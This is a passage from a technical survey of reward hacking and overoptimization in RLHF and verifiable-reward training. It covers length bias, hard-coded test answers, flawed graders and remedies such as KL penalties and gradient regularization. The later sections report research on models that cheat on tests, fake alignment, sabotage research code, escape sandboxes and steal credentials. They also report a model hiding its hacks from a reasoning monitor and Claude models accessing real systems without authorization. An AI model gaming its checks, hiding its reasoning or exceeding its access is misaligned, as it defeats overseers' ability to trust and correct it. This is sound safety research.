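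The researchers suggest combining process reward models with complementary strengths. The Qwen and Skywork models reacted differently to some errors. Inserting an unsupported assumption into a solution lowered the Qwen model's score by 0.78 on average, compared with 0.15 for the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model.

For mathematics, developers can find errors without relying on disagreement between reward models. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) trains one model to turn correct reasoning steps into subtly wrong ones and the reward model to detect them. Automatic mathematical checks identify the wrong steps, so the method can also expose an error that several reward models would all miss, but open-ended conversation has no comparable check. The retrained reward model helped a problem-solving model most on kinds of problems that had not appeared in its own training.

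### Fresh comparisons from the current policy

Developers can also use ordinary policy training to find adversarial examples, and update the reward model on new comparisons of the policy's responses. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, repeated this process for four rounds, using a gold model to label the comparisons. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 prompts. The policy had 410 million parameters and the KL penalty was very weak, so overoptimization could develop.

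In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept positive gold scores even at large distances. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked best. Gains were small after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

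One version trained each reward model on only the newest 1,000 comparisons, the same number as in the first round, and it also avoided the collapse. Its improvement therefore came from which policy had written the responses, not from having more data. The slowing gains fit Gao and colleagues' logarithmic formula for repeated retraining.

Fresh comparisons don't fully repair a policy that has already overoptimized. When Wolf and colleagues continued training from the previous round's policy, it overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. The policy's responses had become less varied, which probably left less room for improvement. Restarting from the original model avoided this problem but discarded the earlier progress.

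New comparisons can correct shared errors only if the labels come from outside the reward model. If a reward model that overrates lists labels its own comparisons, it will label the list as the better response, and training on those labels will make it overrate lists even more.

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of self-labeling as a baseline in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*. At every training step, they updated the reward model's scoring head on the policy's latest responses, using the reward model's own scores to decide which response was better. The length-adjusted win rate rose from 29.5 to 32.0 percent for one chat model, but the win rate on summarization fell from 75.2 to 67.0 percent.

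Their main method also uses labels from the reward model, but gives the reward model the policy's internal activations as extra input. Win rates rose to 35.6 percent on chat and 81.0 percent on summarization. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 72.3 percent to between 77 and 79 percent, which suggests that the activations contain information about quality that the original score did not reflect.

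## Length and other features that accompany quality

Human comparisons of a policy's responses can correct a reward model's errors, but they can also introduce new ones. The best-studied case is length, the earlier example of causal Goodhart. Annotators tend to prefer thorough answers, which tend to be longer, so the reward model learns to reward length and the policy learns to pad its answers.

Even if annotators judged every pair correctly by choosing the more thorough answer, the data would still favor longer answers, and the only mistake would be in what the reward model learned. But annotators may also like length for its own sake, in which case the labels themselves are wrong. Ordinary comparisons can't distinguish these cases, because few of them pair a concise answer with a padded version of it.

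### How much of the gain came from length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter models on three kinds of preferences: human judgments of answers to general questions, votes on technical answers from Stack Exchange, and synthetic preferences between chatbot replies. To separate gains due to length from other improvements, they grouped responses into 20-token length bands and measured how much the reward rose within each band. They also tried replacing the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length.

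| | General questions | Stack Exchange | Chatbot replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate against the starting model, PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, PPO rewarded only for length | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of eight responses | 48% | 57% | 52% |

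On general questions, nearly all the reward gain came from writing longer answers. On all three tasks, training for length alone worked about as well as training on the reward model. However, the judges were language models imitating human annotators, and they may also rate long answers higher.

These models are old and small, but newer measurements show the same pattern. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024), an account of training a family of chatbots, reports that answers grew by 75 tokens under PPO and 110 under DPO, and suggests that length may explain part of the improvement in creative writing. PPO also more than doubled the length of answers in the auditing experiments of 2026. In *RRM* (2024), Liu, Xiong and colleagues used an ordinary reward model to pick the best of 64 responses. The chosen responses beat GPT-4's 57.6 percent of the time before a statistical correction for length and 40.5 percent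 after it.

A slight length bias in the preference data can have a large effect on the reward model. On general questions, the longer answer won only 55.7 percent of comparisons. But among responses to the same prompt, the reward model's scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with length. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward model learned little from most comparisons. Its confident predictions, including many wrong ones, mostly favored the longer answer. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) also found a strong correlation between reward and length, using a different preference dataset. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) split one dataset by whether the preferred response was longer or shorter, and the same starting model learned quite differently from each part.

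### Why the other countermeasures miss it

The members of an ensemble all learn the bias toward longer answers from the same comparisons, so their disagreement doesn't reveal it, and more comparisons of the same kind only reinforce it. If the longer answer wins 60 out of 100 comparisons, the result could just about be due to chance, but if it wins 6,000 out of 10,000, any reward model that fits the data well will favor length, including a pessimistic one.

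Distance penalties do little to prevent longer answers because long answers are already common under the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy's answer lengths are normally distributed, with a mean of 200 tokens and a standard deviation of 60. A policy that writes only the longest tenth of those answers averages about 305 tokens. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is only 2.3 nats, and its density ratio to the reference policy never exceeds 10.

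A stronger KL penalty can shorten answers, but it also limits real improvements. When Singhal and colleagues tripled the KL coefficient, average length fell from 230 to 120 tokens on general questions but hardly changed on the other two tasks. On all three tasks, judges preferred the ordinary PPO policy in 55 to 57 percent of comparisons.

### Separating length from quality

The simplest repair is to balance the data so that longer and shorter answers win equally often. Singhal and colleagues got mixed results from this. On Stack Exchange questions, balancing led to shorter answers that beat those of ordinary PPO 57 percent of the time. On general questions, it lowered the reward model's accuracy from 61.5 to 52.6 percent, little better than guessing. On chatbot replies, the reward model's scores still correlated with length at 0.62.

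Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, instead give the reward model two outputs, a length score $r_L$ and a quality score $r_Q$. Training combines three losses:

1. The sum $r_L + r_Q$ must predict the annotators' choices, as an ordinary reward does.
2. The term $|\rho(r_Q, \text{length})| - \rho(r_L, \text{length})$, where $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch of responses, pushes the length score to follow length and the quality score to be uncorrelated with it.
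3. A third term keeps the weights of the two outputs orthogonal, so that they rely on different features.

Reinforcement learning then uses only $r_Q$. The length score helps during reward model training by accounting for the choices that length predicts, so the quality score doesn't have to.

On held-out comparisons, ODIN reduced the rank correlation between reward and length from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy fell only from 70.1 to 69.2 percent. But some preference for length remained. ODIN was right 82.4 percent of the time when annotators preferred the longer response and 45.4 percent of the time when they preferred the shorter one. Annotators preferred the longer response in 66 percent of pairs, so ODIN must have chosen it in about 73 percent, compared with 78 percent for an ordinary reward model. The preference probably remained because ODIN removes the correlation across responses to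 many different prompts, which can leave a preference for the longer of two responses to the same prompt.

At equal lengths above 210 tokens, GPT-4 rated ODIN's policies higher than policies trained on an ordinary reward model, even when those were trained with a length penalty. Eight students who compared responses of similar length also preferred ODIN's.

ODIN can also overcorrect. If thorough answers really are longer, an accurate quality score should correlate with length, and ODIN's training works against that.

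### Comparisons with responses to other prompts

RRM (robust reward model) doesn't need to know that length is the problem. It assumes that a feature unrelated to the prompt shouldn't decide a comparison. For each prompt, it borrows the responses to two other prompts and adds two kinds of pairs:

- a response to this prompt and a borrowed one, which the on-topic response wins
- two borrowed responses, which tie

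Suppose the preferred response is the longer one in 80 percent of the original pairs. A reward model could then reach 80 percent accuracy by counting words. Liu and colleagues added pairs that compare an on-topic response with one written for a different prompt. Either response is equally likely to be longer, so counting words is right only half the time on these pairs. They kept the added pairs that an ordinary reward model got wrong or was unsure about, and these expanded the training data from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million.

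They then compared the resulting responses with GPT-4's:

| Reward model | Method | Win rate | Win rate corrected for length | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Best of 8 | 50.1% | 36.9% | 3,072 |
| Ordinary | Best of 64 | 57.6% | 40.5% | 2,992 |
| Ordinary | DPO | 41.1% | 33.5% | 2,416 |
| RRM | Best of 8 | 53.2% | 47.7% | 1,770 |
| RRM | Best of 64 | 63.0% | 62.8% | 1,770 |
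| RRM | DPO | 43.3% | 52.5% | 1,723 |
| ODIN | DPO | 37.1% | 48.3% | 1,559 |

With RRM, responses were much shorter and won more often, even without the correction for length. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6 to 84.2 percent overall but fell from 94.6 to 90.6 percent on reasoning. Leaving out the tied pairs hardly changed the DPO results, so most of the improvement came from the comparisons between on-topic and borrowed responses.

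Liu and colleagues offer a proof that the added pairs remove the influence of features unrelated to the prompt. But none of these pairs compares two on-topic answers of different lengths. A reward model that scores on-topic answers above off-topic ones, and then scores longer on-topic answers above shorter ones, would fit all of the added pairs perfectly. The proof doesn't address this possibility.

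The assumption about prompts can also be wrong in two ways. Correct spelling is a real virtue that doesn't depend on the prompt, yet the tied pairs train the reward model to ignore it. RRM also offers little protection against flattery that agrees with a user's mistaken opinion, because that agreement depends on the prompt.

### Rewriting answers to change one quality

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) divides causal remedies into those that weaken the influence of misleading features, such as RRM, and those that strengthen the influence of features that matter. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, combine the two approaches in a method called Crome:

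1. A large language model lists the qualities that make an answer good, such as accuracy and relevance.
2. It rewrites an answer to make one of these qualities better or worse, changing as little else as possible. The better version wins the new comparison.
3. The method attaches pairs of answers, both original and rewritten, to an unrelated question and labels them as ties.
4. The reward model trains on the original comparisons and on the new pairs that an ordinary reward model got wrong or was unsure about.

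Crome includes ties because a rewrite rarely changes only one feature. A more thorough answer is usually longer too, so the rewritten pairs could teach the reward model to favor length. (Crome's theoretical guarantee assumes that changing a real quality never changes a misleading feature, which isn't true here.) The ties weaken this effect but don't remove it. Suppose that longer answers win 60 percent of the comparisons that test length, and that Crome adds two ties for each such comparison. Counting each tie as half a win, the average outcome is then 53 percent, and the extra reward that a simple reward model gives longer answers falls from 0.41 to 0.13.

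A 9-billion-parameter reward model that compares two responses directly reached 81.2 percent accuracy on RewardBench with ordinary training, 82.5 percent with RRM and 87.8 percent with Crome. Crome's gain may come partly from the quality judgments of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which wrote the new examples. When the weaker Gemma 3 27B wrote them, accuracy fell to 85.2 percent, still higher than with RRM.

In best-of-$n$ selection with 32 responses, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice in 45 percent of cases and an ordinary reward model's in 22 percent. With 4 responses, the figures were 28 and 14 percent. Crome won about two thirds of the comparisons that had a winner with either number of responses, and the gap grew only because there were fewer ties. Srivastava and colleagues, however, argue that the gains at large $n$ show robustness to rare misleading features.

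### Whether selection avoids padding

By Garrabrant's test, causal Goodhart should disappear when a system only selects among existing answers. To see why, suppose an answer's length is its thoroughness plus its padding, and that the two are independent and normally distributed among the original model's answers, with variances of 1 and 0.25. An answer selected for being 3 units longer than average then has, on average, 2.4 units of extra thoroughness and 0.6 of extra padding. A policy being trained could instead reach the same length by adding only padding.

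The evidence for this difference is weak. With the ordinary reward model, best-of-64 picked answers that averaged 2,992 characters, longer than the DPO policy's 2,416. Larger $n$ still improved the win rate, but selecting with RRM produced better answers at little more than half the length, so the bias probably reduced quality under selection too. The comparison is imperfect because the experiment measured length rather than padding and the two methods may have optimized to different degrees.

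Singhal and colleagues' results for length alone contradict the prediction. On general questions and chatbot replies, choosing the longest of eight responses did about as well as taking a typical one, while policies trained only for length did clearly better, even though their answers were shorter than the longest of eight. Length was evidently a poor guide to quality among the original model's responses, so selecting for it couldn't help much. It is less clear why training helped. Without a KL penalty, the trained policies' win rates on these two tasks dropped to 53 and 51 percent. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged repetition, so the policy had to lengthen its answers by making them more descriptive.

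Best-of-n selection also fails when the reward model favors a feature that is unrelated to quality among the candidates. Liu and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to about a tenth of the preferred responses in the training data, then to randomly chosen best-of-n candidates. The ordinary reward model favored candidates with the phrase, and RRM favored them less.

In theory, selection and training are more alike than the test implies. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-N Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) shows that best-of-n is essentially equivalent to RLHF on a transformed reward that keeps the same ranking. The exact optimum under a KL penalty only reweights the reference policy's answers, which is itself a kind of selection. Training is therefore most likely to differ from selection when it optimizes much harder, or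 when the policy learns a general habit of writing longer answers. Gui and colleagues also found that a policy trained to imitate best-of-n had high win rates and changed little else about its responses, which is some evidence in favor of selection.

### Knowing which features to correct

These remedies all require some knowledge of which features shouldn't affect the reward. ODIN needs a direct measure of every part of the reward except one. Length is easy to count, but there is no similar count for false confidence or flattery. Wang and colleagues list excessive politeness, formatting and agreement with the user among the other surface features that policies exploit. Crome uses a language model to choose the features, and that model may count polish as quality.

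In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) look for misleading features after training. They estimate what training rewarded by training a scorer to distinguish the trained policy's responses from the starting model's. They then break the scorer's internal activations into simpler features and flag those that add unusually much to the score on known exploits. Developers can retrain the policy without rewarding the flagged features. They don't have to name a feature in advance, but they need a small set of recognized exploits, and annotators who like padded answers may not recognize padding as an exploit.

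Correcting for a feature such as length can create a new exploit, even when developers have identified the right feature. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes training on math problems with equally weighted rewards for correct answers, proper formatting and length control. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.45 to 1.97 while accuracy fell from 26 to 9 percent, because the policy had learned to write short, well-formatted wrong answers. Giving more weight to whichever reward was lagging, unstable or no longer improving largely solved the problem. On one benchmark, a model that scored 86.4 percent before training scored 72.0 percent after training with fixed weights and 86.6 percent with adjustable ones.

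## Flawed tests and graders in reinforcement learning

In mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the learned reward model with a program. An answer checker compares the model's final answer with a known one, and a test suite runs the model's code on chosen inputs. Where no program can judge the result, another language model grades it. Training on such rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Programmatic checks are still open to reward hacking, though Wang and colleagues note that people often assume otherwise. A model can exploit whatever a check doesn't measure, and a coding agent with enough access can rewrite the tests.

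### What changes when the reward is a test

A fixed test normally gives the same result for the same program every time, so an ensemble of copies would make the same mistakes and have no estimation noise to average away. The closest equivalent to noise comes from the choice of test inputs. Suppose a faulty program is right on 80 percent of possible inputs. It passes three randomly chosen tests 51 percent of the time, but twenty tests only 1 percent of the time. Extra tests therefore catch faulty programs that passed by luck, but they catch a program that lists the expected output for each test only if the policy has no access to the new tests.

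Distance penalties don't prevent hard-coding of test answers either, because a program that does this can look like ordinary code, which often handles a few special cases separately. Suppose that on a hard problem the reference policy writes a correct solution once in a thousand attempts and a program that hard-codes the test answers once in fifty. Both pass and earn a reward of 1. Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy keeps the relative odds of equally rewarded responses, so hard-coded programs outnumber correct ones 20 to 1 at every penalty strength. A chi-squared penalty and best-of-n preserve the same ratio. Developers have to change the reward to distinguish the two kinds of program, for example by adding hidden tests.

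Grader models fall between tests and learned reward models. If a grader's scores for the same answer vary, averaging several of them removes some of that noise, but it doesn't remove consistent errors, such as the high scores for templates in Rentschler and Roberts' experiment.

### Why many developers drop the KL penalty

RLVR training runs now commonly omit the KL penalty, although there seems to be no published count of how many do. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write that recent work has generally removed it. They cite the open models GLM-4.5 and Olmo as examples, and Kimi as one whose developers kept the penalty to stabilize training. *SAGE* (2026) lists three papers from 2025 that remove the penalty and several others that weaken or replace it. *Listwise Policy Optimization*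 (2026) sets the penalty's coefficient to zero, citing recent practice.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says the usual argument against penalizing distance from the reference policy is that the penalty is needlessly conservative for models that write long chains of reasoning. Ackermann and colleagues add that it slows training and may not improve the result. There is also less reason to stay near the reference policy when the reward is exact. A learned reward model becomes less reliable on unfamiliar responses, but an answer checker that works correctly is as accurate on unusual solutions as on typical ones. This argument doesn't extend to grader models or to checkers with loopholes.

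Dropping the penalty also has drawbacks. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* describes growing evidence that RLVR makes a model's answers less varied. A single attempt succeeds more often, but the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds can fall below that of the original model. Without a penalty, every policy that always passes earns the same reward, including one that repeats a single solution. The reward is also the same whether that solution is honest or hard-coded, so training may produce either.

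The penalty can also keep training stable. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) tested GRPO, a standard algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. When rewards were sparse, GRPO collapsed without a KL penalty. These models were trained from scratch and had no separate reference model, so the penalty measured distance from the policy that had generated the latest batch of responses. The result is therefore evidence for limiting how far the policy moves in each update, but not for keeping it near its starting point.

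The KL penalty can even steer training toward an exploit. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) analyzes training without known answers, where a response earns its reward by agreeing with the majority of the policy's other responses. The policy can satisfy this rule by always giving the same answer, right or wrong. GRPO's usual penalty for a token is

$$\phi(r) = r - \log r - 1,$$

where $r$ is the token's probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under the current one. Raising a one-token answer from 10 percent to near certainty gives $r = 0.1$ and a penalty of 1.4. A policy that improves its reasoning may have to change hundreds of tokens. If it doubles the probability of 500 of them, each incurs a penalty of 0.19, or 97 in total. With a coefficient of 0.04, the collapsed answer loses 0.06 in reward and the better reasoning loses 3.9, more than the whole reward for agreement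 if that reward is 1. This is the same weakness that low-KL exploits reveal in theory.

### Written rules as a reward

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* tests training-time defences on 32 real regulations, as they stood before lawmakers or institutions closed known loopholes, and on 40 invented rule systems. One language model proposes a strategy, a second works out its consequences under the rules, and the outcome determines the reward. The first model receives no instruction to look for loopholes. After each round, the system adds patches for the loopholes found so far, and strategies that violate a patch earn nothing.

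During training, the model rediscovered 61 percent of the historical loopholes. Sampling the same number of strategies from the untrained model found 54 percent, so it could already find many of these exploits without training. The researchers then tested several defences on three of the regulations, which cover insider trading, corporate tax and bankruptcy. Without any defence, the model found 70 percent of the loopholes during training. With KL penalties of five strengths, it found between 67 and 73 percent. Making its output much less random had the largest effect, but it still found 57 percent.

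These figures probably understate what a KL penalty can do. They show whether the policy found a loophole during training, not how often it used it. Each run also had only ten rounds of six strategies, so the policy had little time to move away from its starting point, and the penalty had little movement to limit.

Patching the rules only partly worked. The researchers extended training to 100 rounds on five regulations, and new loopholes kept appearing until the end. For airline ticket rules, the run produced 65 loopholes and 54 patches. Later strategies often reused an earlier exploit, reworded to comply with the patch. Many patches had ruled out a visible form of the exploit without changing what the rules rewarded. Developers who repair a test suite one failure at a time could have the same problem.

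### The argument for flat regions

Ackermann and colleagues steer training toward policies for which they expect the proxy reward to be accurate, without changing the reward or tying the policy to its starting point. They argue that many exploits are narrow peaks in the proxy reward. For example, odd formatting may lead a grader to accept a wrong answer, while a slightly different format does not.

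To avoid such peaks, they penalize the gradient, which measures how quickly the average reward changes as training adjusts the policy's parameters. If $J(\phi)$ is the average proxy reward of a policy with parameters $\phi$, training maximizes

$$J(\phi) - \gamma\,\|\nabla J(\phi)\|^2,$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient is zero at the top of any smooth peak, narrow or wide, but training never sits exactly at the top. Consider two peaks of equal height, where the reward falls by $\tfrac12 x^2$ at distance $x$ from the top of one and by $50x^2$ at the same distance from the other. At $x = 0.1$, the squared gradient is 0.01 on the wide peak and 100 on the narrow one.

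The link from flatness to accuracy has two further steps. At a flat maximum, small changes to the parameters barely affect the average reward, and under some assumptions it follows that similar responses rarely receive very different scores. Now suppose the true reward changes only gradually, so that two responses within distance $\delta$ of each other differ in true reward by at most $L\delta$. If the proxy scores of two such responses differ by more than some larger amount $K$, the proxy must be wrong about that pair. Let $P$ be the probability that two responses drawn from the policy form such a pair. Then the proxy's loss in predicting people's choices exceeds that of the true reward by at least

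$$2\big(\sigma(K) - \sigma(L\delta)\big)^2 P.$$

With $L\delta = 0.5$ and $K = 3$, this comes to $0.22P$. A policy that avoids sharp differences in score lowers $P$ and removes this source of error, though other errors may remain.

The proof assumes that a response is a point in continuous space and that the policy adds normally distributed noise to it. But language models write discrete tokens, and it is unclear how to measure the distance between two responses. Ackermann and colleagues suggest comparing meanings, perhaps using the model's internal activations. They acknowledge, however, that the true reward in a reasoning task may not change gradually from one response to another, because only one answer is correct. In code, for example, changing one character can break a correct program.

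A reward model can also be wrong across a flat region. If it overrates every answer in list format by about the same amount, small changes to a list barely change its score, so the gradient penalty does not discourage lists. Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method could even cause reward hacking if the proxy has flat but incorrect maxima, though they did not see this in their experiments. The method therefore targets extremal Goodhart and exploitation that depend on narrow peaks, and it does little against a broad bias of the causal Goodhart type.

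### Resetting the reference policy

Before penalizing the gradient directly, Ackermann and colleagues studied an existing technique that seems to reduce it indirectly. The technique keeps a KL penalty but periodically resets the reference policy to the current policy. In a run that summarized Reddit posts, the gradient grew after each reset while the reward rose quickly, then shrank once the reward had leveled off. As the gradient shrank, the reward model's prediction loss on the policy's latest summaries also fell, and small random changes to the parameters reduced the reward less. The next stage therefore began with a more accurate reward model, although nobody had retrained it.

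These experiments used a gold model with 8 billion parameters, and the table gives the share of summaries that it preferred to reference summaries:

| Model | Before RLHF | DPO | GRPO with a fixed reference | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 45.9% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.0% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 0.5B | 16.4% | 48.5% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 28.1% | 71.6% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

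Resets seem to do more than weaken the KL penalty, since none of the weaker fixed penalties tested on the smaller Pythia model matched them. If each stage reached its exact optimum, resetting the reference would be equivalent to weakening the penalty. With a fixed reference, the optimum is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. If that policy becomes the new reference, the next optimum is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{2r/\beta}$, the same as for a single stage with half the penalty. After $i$ stages, the result is the same as with a penalty of $\beta/i$.

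The exact optimum would be the same, so the benefit must come from how training reaches the policy. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the benefit to the smaller gradient. The measurements within each stage fit that explanation but don't prove it, because resets also require many more training steps, and the gradient, the sharpness and the prediction loss could all fall for another reason as training settles.

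### Gradient regularization against a KL penalty

The direct method, gradient regularization, is cheap because it reuses the responses that training has already sampled. It computes the gradient $g$, moves the parameters a small distance $\varepsilon g$, and computes the gradient $g^+$ there. The difference gives the direction in which the squared gradient grows:

$$\frac{g^+ - g}{\varepsilon} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\nabla\|g\|^2.$$

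Training then moves partly away from that direction. In one setup, this increased the update time from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds per step, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

Ackermann and colleagues used learned reward models to train Qwen models of three sizes to follow general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied the preferences and judged the results. The largest model, with 3 billion parameters, beat reference answers 59.2 percent of the time with gradient regularization, 52.8 percent with a KL penalty and 44.2 percent with neither. For the two smaller models, gradient regularization beat the KL penalty by only 1.6 points. Resets did about as well as an ordinary KL penalty, except on the largest model, where they did worse. The researchers tuned the strength of each method and stopped each run early based on its win rate, so these figures compare the best policies, not how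 well each method prevents a decline over long training.

They also repeated the whole procedure, including training the reward model, for the middle-sized model. Gradient regularization had its clearest advantage when the reward model was weak. With the most accurate reward model, resets did slightly better.

For checkers and graders, they used the grade-school problems of GSM8K. The checker's reward combined a correct answer with the required format. The grader was a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that saw the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. These are the shares of test problems that the trained models solved:

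| Training | Checker, 0.5B model | Checker, 1.5B model | Grader, 0.5B model | Grader, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

With the checker, the KL penalty did not help and reduced the smaller model's accuracy by 8 points, which supports the decision to drop it. With the grader, dropping the penalty badly hurt the larger model. Policies trained without it learned to write extra brackets and made-up HTML tags, which raised the grader's score while accuracy fell. Even showing the grader the correct answer did not prevent this. The gradient grew sharply as the problem began, which might serve as a warning sign.

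The results with checkers are weaker evidence about flawed tests than they first appear. On GSM8K, the policy trained without a penalty concentrated on the format, which was easier to get right than the answer. This is a conflict between two parts of the reward, similar to the one seen in the short, well-formatted wrong answers that Yuan and colleagues found. But Ackermann and colleagues also describe a form of reward hacking on MATH, a set of harder problems, where the reward checked the answers. After step 250, accuracy without a penalty fell from 15.2 to 14.3 percent on the hardest fifth of the questions and rose slightly on the easiest fifth. With gradient regularization, accuracy rose in every group and ended at 57.6 percent overall, compared with 54.8 percent without a penalty.

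That is a useful improvement in training, but it is unclear which flaw in the proxy the policy exploited. Without a penalty, accuracy also fell on questions of medium difficulty, where a correct answer gets the same reward as on an easy question. The problem looks more like unstable or uneven learning than a gap between proxy and true reward. None of the experiments used a test suite that accepts wrong programs, so we don't know how gradient regularization handles hard-coded answers. Its assumption that similar responses deserve similar rewards is also weakest for code.

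### Hacking in production training

Developers' own reports cover tests closer to those that companies use. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real coding environments that were open to such cheating. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways that the training had never rewarded, such as pretending to be aligned and trying to sabotage research code.

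Of the three successful remedies, only preventing the model from cheating during training targeted the hacking itself. The other two limited its wider effects. One was more varied safety training. Ordinary safety training on chat prompts had made the model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved as an agent. The other was inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions present cheating as acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but it didn't develop the broader misbehavior. A plausible reason is that cheating with permission doesn't teach a model that it is the kind of system that breaks rules.

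Inoculation prompting protects against bad behavior spreading from a flawed test to other situations, but it leaves the overoptimization in place. The model still earns a high proxy reward for work that developers don't want, and a user who needs working code is no better off.

In a newer Anthropic report, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) repeat the experiment on a larger scale. They trained a large model on 80 production environments they knew were hackable, as a stand-in for a training run without the company's usual precautions. In simulated security tests, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other organizations' systems to obtain an answer key. The model they started from never made an unauthorized attack in these tests.

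The harm was narrower than in the 2025 experiment. The new model misbehaved when a grader or a score was in view but otherwise appeared aligned, which made the misbehavior hard to detect with ordinary alignment tests. The researchers found no evidence of research sabotage or self-preservation. They recommend attacking training environments in advance to find loopholes, monitoring training transcripts, and using inoculation prompting to limit the consequences of any hacking that remains. They expect hacking to become harder to eliminate as models improve.

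### A penalty on the written reasoning

Monitoring training transcripts depends on models writing down what they are doing. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a small Google training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's safety report on the model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Over the course of training, the frequency of hacking-related terms in the reasoning fell by 61 percent, while the frequency of solution features that suggest hacking rose by 26 percent. The share of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

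The figures measure different things, and a rough calculation shows that the first would be misleading by itself. If the number of hacks also rose by 26 percent, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks rose from 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. Someone who tracked only the wording would have seen a large improvement even though the model was hacking more.

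This is another case of causal Goodhart, with the penalty on reasoning as the flawed proxy. Mentions of a shortcut in the reasoning accompany the shortcut but don't cause it, so training can remove the mentions without removing the shortcut. The penalty also makes auditing less effective, because a monitor that reads the reasoning has less to find. Google cites the incident as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

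The report compares this with a similar run in which the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the penalty is the likely cause of the silence in the other run. The report has only one small run of each kind, so the size of the effect could be quite different in another model.

### Which change caused the improvement

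Reports like these are good evidence that a failure can happen in realistic training, which small experiments can't establish, but weaker evidence about why a remedy works. The model that Qi and colleagues trained differed from its starting point both in the hacks it had learned and in how much reinforcement learning it had undergone. Separating the effects of these two differences would require training the same starting model for as long on repaired versions of the same 80 environments. The hacks also aren't classified by mechanism in any of the reports, so we can't tell whether a remedy stopped extrapolation errors, misleading features or deliberate exploitation.

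Anthropic's account of its security incidents has the same limit. In July 2026, the company disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during three security evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In a later assessment, Anthropic found no single root cause. Biased reasoning had declined from one production model to the next, and the company hypothesizes, with some evidence, that updated training environments caused the decline. Its pre-release tests had not revealed how severe the problem was.

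Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. But successive models differ in their tests, monitoring and safety training, among other things, so we can't tell from a lower rate of cheating which remedy produced it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a way to find out, called trait selection decomposition, which measures how much each pressure in training makes a given trait more or less common. Applied to a production run, it could in principle show whether the measured rate of cheating fell because a repaired test no longer rewarded cheating or because a penalty only made it harder to detect.
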